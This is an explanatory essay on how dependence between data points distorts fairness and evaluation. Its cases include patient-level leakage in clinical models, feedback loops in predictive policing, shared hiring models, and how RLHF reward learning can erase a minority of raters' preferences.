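Suppose the extra-care programme has 10,000 records from each of two groups. Group A's records come from 1,000 patients and group B's from 100. Let m be the number of records per patient and ρ the correlation between two records from the same patient, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With independent records, the variance of an average is the variance of one record divided by n. Here each record also overlaps with m − 1 others, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The n records are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

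effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the design effect to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when it assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method. With ρ = 0.5, the two groups of patients compare as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 10,000 | 10,000 |
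| Patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Records per patient | 10 | 100 |
| Design effect | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Effective sample size | 1,818 | 198 |

An average for group B is about three times as uncertain as one for group A, even though the dataset looks balanced by record count. Collecting more records from the same patients would hardly help, because group B's effective sample size can't exceed 200, the number of patients divided by ρ. Only adding new patients can raise that limit.

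The correlation depends on what is measured. A patient's blood group is the same in every record, so for blood group the effective sample size is the number of patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a similar range for patients who share a medical practice, with an effective sample size between the number of practices and the number of patients. In educational research most of these correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, but even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. With ρ = 0.05, group B's 10,000 records would be equivalent to 1,681 independent ones. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to how much a trained model can learn.

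Real datasets can be very uneven in this way. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) used 124,427 recordings of heart activity that 7,412 people had made at home. More than a quarter of these people supplied one recording each, while one person supplied 3,689. Men made up 71% of the people but supplied 81% of the recordings, because they averaged 19 recordings each and women averaged 11. The researchers limited each person to six recordings, chosen at random, which reduced men's share of the recordings to 73%.

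### Testing on people the model already knows

Repeated records from the same person also distort test scores. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with a hypothetical test that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person has ten records. If the team holds out records at random, the model has already seen other records from everyone in the test set, a problem engineers call leakage. The model scores 100% because it has learned to identify each person by their speed, for example that the person who walks at 0.4 is healthy, instead of learning to detect the disease. If the team holds out all of one person's records at a time, the model misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and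 scores about 50%.

Mousavi and colleagues measured the effect by testing their models both ways. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual blood pressure, where 1 is perfect. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, and diastolic the lower.

| | Split by recording | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Men, systolic | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Women, systolic | 0.58 | 0.35 |
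| Men, diastolic | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Women, diastolic | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Splitting by recording also removed the limit of six recordings per person, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. When tested on new people, the models did little better than guessing the median every time. For men's systolic pressure, their average error was 11.8 units, compared with 12.3 for guessing the median.

Leakage can hide a disparity between groups as well as a model's poor performance. For systolic pressure, splitting the data by recording makes the models look equally good for men and women, but splitting by person shows that they did somewhat better for women. The men had more recordings per person, which may have inflated their score more.

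The hidden gap could be much larger between the groups in the extra-care example. After a random split, nearly every test record belongs to a patient who also has records in the training data, so the model might score 95% in both groups. On new patients, it might score 85% in group A, where it trained on 1,000 people, and 65% in group B, where it trained on 100. An audit that used the random split would report no disparity.

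Short recordings cut into many pieces are especially prone to leakage. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, trained models to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease from two-second segments of brain activity. Testing only on people absent from the training data lowered balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's. The 15,014 ADHD segments came from only 121 children, and even with a correct split, the 95% confidence interval for the best model ran from 66% to 80%.

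*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* confirms that a model can appear to detect depression when it is only recognising people. The researchers trained a classifier to identify individuals, without giving it any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. This separated people with depression from the others perfectly. A depression model tested on new people still scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing, so in that dataset leakage (testing on people who were also in the training data) had exaggerated a real ability.

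The mistake is common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that made clinical predictions from phones and wearable sensors, and found that almost half had split their data by record. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all its criteria for credible results.

Splitting by person isn't always right, however. If a model will predict the future health of patients already in its dataset, Saeb and colleagues recommend training on those patients' earlier records and testing on later ones. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* points out that a split by person can still overstate a model's performance if its developers keep adjusting it to do well on the same small dataset.

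### Error bars on language-model tests

Questions in language model evaluations also come in clusters, such as ten questions about one passage or one question in many translations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that the usual standard errors are unreliable for such questions, and recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within each cluster.

Treating data points as independent can make a disparity between groups seem more certain than it is. Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions in each of two dialects, and the model answers 80% correctly in one and 76% in the other. If the questions were independent, the 4-point gap would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the auditor would call it statistically significant. If there are ten questions about each passage, and the correctness of answers about the same passage has a correlation of 0.3,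 the standard error is 3.6 points and the gap could easily be due to chance.

A comparison of different kinds of language model has to treat each model's answers as one cluster, however many there are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

### Scores that depend on a person's contacts

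People tend to have friends, colleagues and neighbours like themselves, a pattern that sociologists call homophily, so one person's record gives information about the people connected to them. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) says that most fairness research ignores such links. Some prediction methods, such as graph neural networks, use them deliberately by repeatedly combining each person's data with that of their contacts, a process called message passing. *FairProp* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses of these networks.

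Suppose a lender rates credit records out of 100, and the average is 70 in group A and 60 in group B. 90% of each person's contacts belong to their own group. In each round of message passing, each person's score moves halfway towards the average score of their contacts. Two applicants, one from each group, both have a record of 70 and contacts typical of their groups.

| | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B |
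|---|---|---|
| Own record | 70 | 70 |
| Score after one round | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Score after two rounds | 69.1 | 63.5 |

In the first round, the first applicant's contacts average 69 and the second's average 61, so the two applicants end up 4 points apart despite having the same record. After the second round, the two applicants are 5.6 points apart. The gap between the two groups' averages shrinks from 10 points to 8.1, but differences between people in the same group shrink faster, to a quarter of their original size, so group membership explains more of the remaining differences.

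The lender never entered anyone's group membership into the model. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same process in general terms and notes that a model can pick up group membership this way even when it is not among the inputs. *FairProp* cites several studies in which message passing amplified group bias and led to unequal predictions.

Information about contacts can still be useful, especially for an applicant with little credit history. *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information* (2019) shows mathematically that this information can help a lender judge who will repay. It also identifies a risk that people with high scores will avoid connections with disadvantaged people to protect their scores, which would leave the disadvantaged with even weaker networks. This is a prediction from a model, not a measurement of how real borrowers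 behave.

### Recommending contacts and routes

Social networks suggest people to follow, often by looking at friends of friends. If you follow 20 people, and 15 of them follow Ana while two follow Ben, the software suggests Ana. Each new follower makes the software more likely to suggest Ana to someone else.

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated how five algorithms that recommend links change a network over time. Most of the networks had 1,000 members, 30% of them from a minority group. In each of 30 rounds, every member followed the algorithm's top suggestion and dropped one existing link at random. The researchers then ranked everyone by PageRank, a measure of importance that gives more weight to links from important members, and counted how many of the top 10% belonged to the minority.

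None of the algorithms used group membership, but four of the five reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. Those four also made popular members more popular. The exception, Node2Vec, recommends people with a similar position in the network, and it spread followers more evenly.

The harm also occurred without homophily. Three of the algorithms hurt minorities most when members of both groups mainly followed people from the other group. In those networks, minority members came to have a larger share of their links within their own group, yet the minority still lost places at the top. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't checked the results against real networks, where people also ignore most suggestions.

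A randomised test at LinkedIn provides better evidence about a working product. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) reports that sending job seekers alerts within minutes of a vacancy appearing increased activity among both well-connected and poorly connected members, but more among the poorly connected. The researchers, who worked for LinkedIn, suggest that these members were less likely to hear about a job from someone they knew. The size of the effect is unknown because the researchers multiplied the published percentages by a random number to keep the real ones confidential. The test shows that a platform can counteract an advantage that comes from connections, but not how much LinkedIn's other features add to that advantage.

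Route-finding software can concentrate attention on certain places in a similar way. If it sends everyone along the shortest path, only the shops on that path get passing trade. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that software designed to improve overall traffic flow could ruin local businesses in some neighbourhoods by diverting all their foot traffic. Spreading travellers over several routes of similar length might reduce this inequality, if they accept the slightly longer ones.

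### Police records that depend on patrols

A system's decisions can also determine what data it receives. The tax audits had this problem because ordinary audit records cover only people the IRS chose to check. Repeatedly training a model on such records can reinforce its past choices.

Predictive policing is the best-known example. PredPol, once one of the largest suppliers in the United States, divided a city into squares and forecast crime in each one from the type, place and time of recorded crimes. Its published algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks:

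predicted rate = background rate + Σ θω · e^(−ωt)

The sum covers past crimes recorded in the square, and t is the time since each of them. The constants θ and ω determine how much a recorded crime raises the forecast and how quickly the effect fades. Police then patrol the squares with the highest forecasts. The formula doesn't include race, but it can't distinguish a square with more crime from one where police record more of it.

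Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California:

1. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey.
2. They compared this map with police records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.
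3. They ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent extra patrols to each square.
4. They ran it again, but added 20% to the crimes recorded in every square it selected and included the additions in later forecasts.

In step 3, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. That disparity came from the existing records, because the simulated patrols had not yet affected the data. In step 4, which tested feedback, the forecasts for targeted squares exceeded those for other squares by a growing margin. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how feedback could work but not how strong it is in practice.

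Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and didn't forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included reports as well as arrests. The researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys estimate it independently. Critics also noted that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG answered that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. This is a reasonable defence of a rough map of drug use, and the feedback result doesn't depend on the map being right.

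### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with a simple model. A city has two regions and one officer. An urn contains red balls for region A and black balls for region B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each region so far.

1. Each morning, draw a ball, send the officer to the matching region, and put the ball back.
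2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat the next day.

If both regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls in the urn should approach 50%. Instead, starting with one ball of each colour, the long-run share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, depending on which region happens to record more crimes early on. If crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B, the officer eventually spends almost all the time in B, when the correct share would be about 52%.

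Black balls can take a very long time to dominate the urn. When their rate is a tenth higher than that of red balls, their number grows roughly as the 1.1 power of the number of red balls. An urn that started with 100 of each would need about 3.5 trillion balls before 90% were black. For regions this similar, early chance matters more in practice than the long-run outcome.

The process is much faster when differences are larger and the system discards old data, as PredPol did. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland regions with the most recorded drug crime, giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, one region should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

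Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier region about 60% of patrols, which is still too many but far from 100%. The loop is therefore strongest for offences that the police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for those that victims usually report, such as burglary.

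### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit a region. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new one only if the two drawn balls have different colours.

Suppose both regions have a 10% crime rate, but the officer spends 90 of 100 days in A.

| | Region A | Region B |
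|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 90 | 10 |
| Crimes discovered | 9 | 1 |
| Share of discoveries kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes added to the data | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The recorded crime in A and B is now equal. In general, if a share p of patrols go to A, the chance of adding a crime is p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p for B. The patrol shares cancel in the ratio of these two chances, leaving the ratio of the crime rates. A police force could apply this filter to the data without changing the software. In simulated years with PredPol's algorithm and this filter, forecasts varied around the correct shares but remained noisy, because the filter throws away many of the crimes discovered (more than 80% in the example).

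The correction assumes that a patrol is equally likely to discover a given crime in either region. If officers search more people in A than in B on each visit, A's crime rate will still look too high. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail in that case. They also assume that police should spend time in each region in proportion to its crime, an objective that residents might reject for minor drug offences.

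### Evidence from police forces that used the software

The news organisation The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac's study did not use predictions made for a real police force, and that companies have rarely released the data needed for independent reviews. The Markup analysed predictions PredPol had made for police forces and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Feedback could have contributed to this disparity, but so could differences in crime or in how often residents call the police.

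The strongest counterevidence is a randomised trial in Los Angeles, reported by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Officers patrolled areas chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others, and the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss.

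However, the trial addressed a narrower question than the simulations. The analysts also relied on police records, so both methods could have sent officers to the same heavily policed streets. Because the two methods alternated within the same areas, crimes discovered under one could affect where the other later sent officers, which makes a slowly growing feedback loop hard to detect.

A police force could test for feedback directly by sending a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random, as the IRS does when it audits some taxpayers at random. In the urn model, an officer who picks a region at random each day learns the true crime rates.

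## When many decisions come from one supplier's models

Someone who fails to get one job usually applies for another, on the assumption that the next employer will judge the application afresh. If employers do decide independently, the chance that all of them turn a person down is the product of their separate rejection rates:

chance of rejection everywhere = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₖ

Here qᵢ is the share of applicants that employer i rejects. If two employers each reject 40%, the chance that both reject the same person is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. With a third such employer, the chance that all three reject the same person falls to 6.4%.

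The calculation fails when the employers use the same screening software. If both run one model on the same information, the second rejects exactly the people the first rejected, and the chance stays at 40%. When the models are similar but not identical, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the two decisions:

chance that both reject = q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

With q = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 28%. Each employer still rejects 40% of its applicants in all three cases, so neither could detect the difference from its own records. Wrongly treating training data as i.i.d. misleads the people who build a model, but here the dependence is between decisions and it harms the applicants.

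Researchers call a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture. Hiring is a likely example. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single supplier, HireVue. Derek Mobley, who is suing another supplier, Workday, says that companies using its software passed him over for more than 100 jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

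### One set of game results for many jobs

The best evidence comes from a third supplier, pymetrics, which gave outside researchers its records under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

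Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The model therefore scores applicants from 0 to 1 on their resemblance to current employees, a proxy for being good at the job. Pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58.2% of applicants. Positions attract about 2,400 applications each, so recruiters are unlikely to look at the people it doesn't recommend. The researchers treat those people as rejected, although they could not see the employers' final decisions.

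Pymetrics stores the game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Someone who applies to five of its clients in one summer is therefore judged five times on a single performance. Some 42 models served more than one employer, and applying to a second employer that uses the same model is pointless. Few people in the data did this, so most of the dependence came from different models that gave similar weight to the same results.

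### Rejection from every position

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the particular positions each person applied to. The actual rate of total rejection was significantly higher than this baseline, however many applications people had made.

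The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position.

The baseline also assumes that everyone who applies to a position has the same chance there, which would be false even if no employers shared software. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak and face a 60% chance. Each employer still rejects 40% overall. If ten employers decide independently about each applicant, 0.3% of applicants are rejected by all ten, almost 30 times the 0.01% that the baseline predicts. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data could therefore arise because different models rate the same applicants as suitable. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone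 would have done the job, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection.

Between 2019 and 2021, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Bommasani and colleagues used this experiment as a comparison, treating applications with the same name and personal details as coming from one person. Of the invented people with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from no firm, compared with the 6.4% expected if firms decided independently. Across all numbers of applications per person, the differences from this baseline were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.69).

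Bommasani and colleagues take this to suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by one supplier. But Kline and colleagues had made their applications equally appealing, so the firms had no strong and weak candidates to agree about. The comparison therefore can't rule out that employers with separate software would also reject many of the same real applicants. The reuse of game results is better evidence that pymetrics itself contributes, because anyone who plays badly one day keeps those results for up to 330 days.

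Because a model always gives the same output for the same input, researchers can test whether rejected applicants could have succeeded by applying elsewhere, which would be impossible with human recruiters. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and obtained usable results for 939. Even the least successful of these applicants was recommended by 52 models, or 11%.

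Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They drew each person's applications at random from a pool of about 145 models on average, each of which shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced. It took 25 applications for the share of people rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

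Total rejection declines slowly because a few people have poor chances with most models. Ten randomly chosen models would all reject the person with 52 recommendations about a third of the time, and 25 models would all do so about 6% of the time. The figure of 25 is approximate, since 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. It is also based only on recommendations, which get an application as far as a human recruiter.

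### Pooled audits and job-by-job audits

The same study shows how the choice of evaluation metric can hide a group disparity. With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, above the warning level of 0.8, and the other groups' ratios are higher.

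Pymetrics' own researchers had published similar results. The company also pooled all its models when it tested them on 2022 applications for an audit under New York City's law on hiring tools. BABL AI, an outside auditor, reviewed those tests. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gives impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and an overall verdict of "PASS". It adds that the audit does not certify the model as free of bias.

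US guidance on discrimination, however, applies to each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both jobs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
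| Black applicants recommended | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants recommended | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Lower rate divided by higher rate | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the test, in opposite directions, but the pooled figures look equal. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance gains nothing from being favoured for the warehouse job.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact when a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

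| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row compares each group with the most recommended group for the same position. The second row corrects for the false alarms that hundreds of tests will produce. Without this correction, the shares of positions with adverse impact would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

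Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview (Smith's *Q&A*, 2026) that the warehouse and finance example is roughly the pattern they found. Their counts suggest that dilution mattered more than cancelling, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Suppose the models recommend 58% of white applicants for each of ten equally popular jobs. If they recommend 55% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 29% for the tenth, the pooled impact ratio is about 0.90, as in the real data, although the ratio for the tenth job is 0.5.

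Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of applicants of every race, and the model for another recommends 40%. If four fifths of group A apply to the first job and the rest to the second, while group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 72% for A and 48% for B, an impact ratio of 0.67. An employer would then look for bias in models that recommend both groups at the same rate.

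Testing each job separately, however, leaves small samples. If a model recommends 17 of 30 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants for a position, the impact ratio is 0.76, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. A small employer's model could pass such a test for years while disadvantaging the same group. Grouping similar jobs gives larger samples but brings back the problem of averages hiding adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the results by type of occupation, adverse impact was visible only in architecture and engineering.

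A disparity that passes the pooled test can still matter to people who apply repeatedly. At the overall rejection rates of 47.5% for Black applicants and 41.7% for white applicants, four independent decisions would leave 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of white applicants with no recommendation. Black applicants are 0.90 times as likely as white applicants to be recommended on a single application, but they would be 1.7 times as likely to be rejected on all four.

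The study doesn't establish what caused the disparities. Players don't give their name or race in the games, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a friend told her that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She also points out that the models are trained on data from each firm's current employees, who may not be diverse. If they aren't, a larger and more diverse pool of applicants would not change what the model selects for.

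About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They expect this makes their counts too low, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. People who report their race may also differ from those who don't, which could bias the rates in either direction. London was the most common city among applicants, so US law probably doesn't cover all the jobs. Where it does, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

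The results describe one supplier that uses games, and may not hold for software that reads CVs. The data also end in 2022, before employers could use today's language models for screening. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment.

### How a more accurate shared ranking can produce worse hires

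Shared software that repeatedly rejects the same people can also lead employers to make worse hires, even when it is more accurate than the employers' own judgement, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use either its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

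An invented example with three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary, shows how this works. Recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. When either ranks that candidate lower, second and third place are equally likely. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

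| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| Firm uses its recruiters | 37.5% | 40.6% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, slightly lower than the 40.6% they would have if both relied on recruiters. With a shared ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second. With separate rankings, it gets a new assessment of the candidates, which may correct the first firm's mistake. If the algorithm were accurate enough, its accuracy would make up for the loss of that second assessment.

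Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguish this loss of quality from the harm to applicants whom a shared algorithm locks out. The pymetrics study measured something closer to the harm to locked-out applicants. It had no data on job performance, so it neither supports nor contradicts their theorem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about the loss of quality. It calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. A small total loss could still fall mostly on the same few applicants.

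*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared ranking would lock people out of work at all. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next chooses from a smaller pool, so a candidate one firm passes over may be the best one left for another. This argument holds when firms move down a list until they fill their vacancies. Pymetrics' standard method instead compares each score with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so an applicant who scores 0.45 remains below it however many stronger candidates have already found jobs.

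## One reward for many raters

A shared hiring model applies one judgement to many applicants. Tuning a language model involves pooling in the other direction, because developers combine the judgements of many people into one score. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps:

1. Train the language model on good example answers. This gives a starting model.
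2. Show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores.
3. Adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

The result is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the tuned model gives each possible answer.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

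P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a gap between rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

The formula uses the same r for every rater. The model fits the same rewards whether 100 raters each choose answer a 60% of the time because the decision is close, or 60 raters always choose a and 40 always choose b. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the formula treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but less so for a question about religion or a joke that some people find cruel. Even trained raters often disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024),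 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, report disagreement in 23% and 37% of comparisons in two well-known projects.

### How a 40% minority disappears

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer a and 40% prefer answer b. The fitted reward gap x satisfies σ(x) = 0.6, which gives x = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. So far the reward model has recorded the split correctly.

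The third step then maximises the average reward minus a penalty weight λ multiplied by the policy's distance from the starting model. Engineers measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The best policy has a simple form:

share of an answer ∝ starting share × e^(reward/λ)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds of a over b become 1.5^(1/λ).

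| Penalty weight λ | Share of answers that are a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model gives the answer that 40% of raters preferred less than 2% of the time, even though all their votes were in the data. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make the 60% estimate more precise. With no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

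Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The starting model also affects the result. With λ = 1 and a starting model that gives a only 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it 14% of the time, even though it has 60% support. If the starting model never gives an answer, the tuned model won't either. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, one answer usually had a much higher starting probability than the other, perhaps because a longer answer's probability is the product of more terms and so tends to be lower.

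Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, −log(probability of the answer), which makes the policy give each answer in proportion to the reward model's preference for it. They had to restrict the bonus to answers that are plausible under the starting model, because otherwise it also rewards gibberish. On the language model Llama-2-7B, the remedy reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. A drawback was that the answers became almost twice as long in one setting.

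Matching the raters' split isn't automatically better for users. If users are also split 60/40, a policy that gives answer *a* 98% of the time gives about 60% of them the answer they prefer, while a policy that matches the split does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Under matching, the minority gets its preferred answer 40% of the time instead of 2%, but the majority gets its own 60% of the time instead of 98%.

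### Reward learning as a Borda count

With three or more answers, pooling raters' choices can even favour an answer that most people like less than another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another candidate answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

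Their example has three answers, with numbers for how much each rater values them.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of wins against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Most raters prefer a to b, most prefer a to c, and a has by far the highest average value. But b receives the highest reward, because 90% of raters prefer it to c and only 60% prefer a to c. The fitted reward for b is only about 0.15 higher than for a. Even so, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting policy that gives each response equally often, the trained policy gives b 81% of the time and a 19%.

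Removing c would make a rank first again, so the ranking of the two leading answers depends on whether anyone compared them with a third that few people want. Adding a paraphrase of c would raise b's average to 73% and leave a's at 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer. The reward can then depend on how often the sampling software happened to repeat an answer.

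It is debatable whether b is the wrong choice. The 40% who place no value on a all get something from b, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to pick compromises that no group strongly opposes. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists known defects that RLHF inherits, including the failure to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. Many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. That rule would choose a, but it removes the 40% from the training data.

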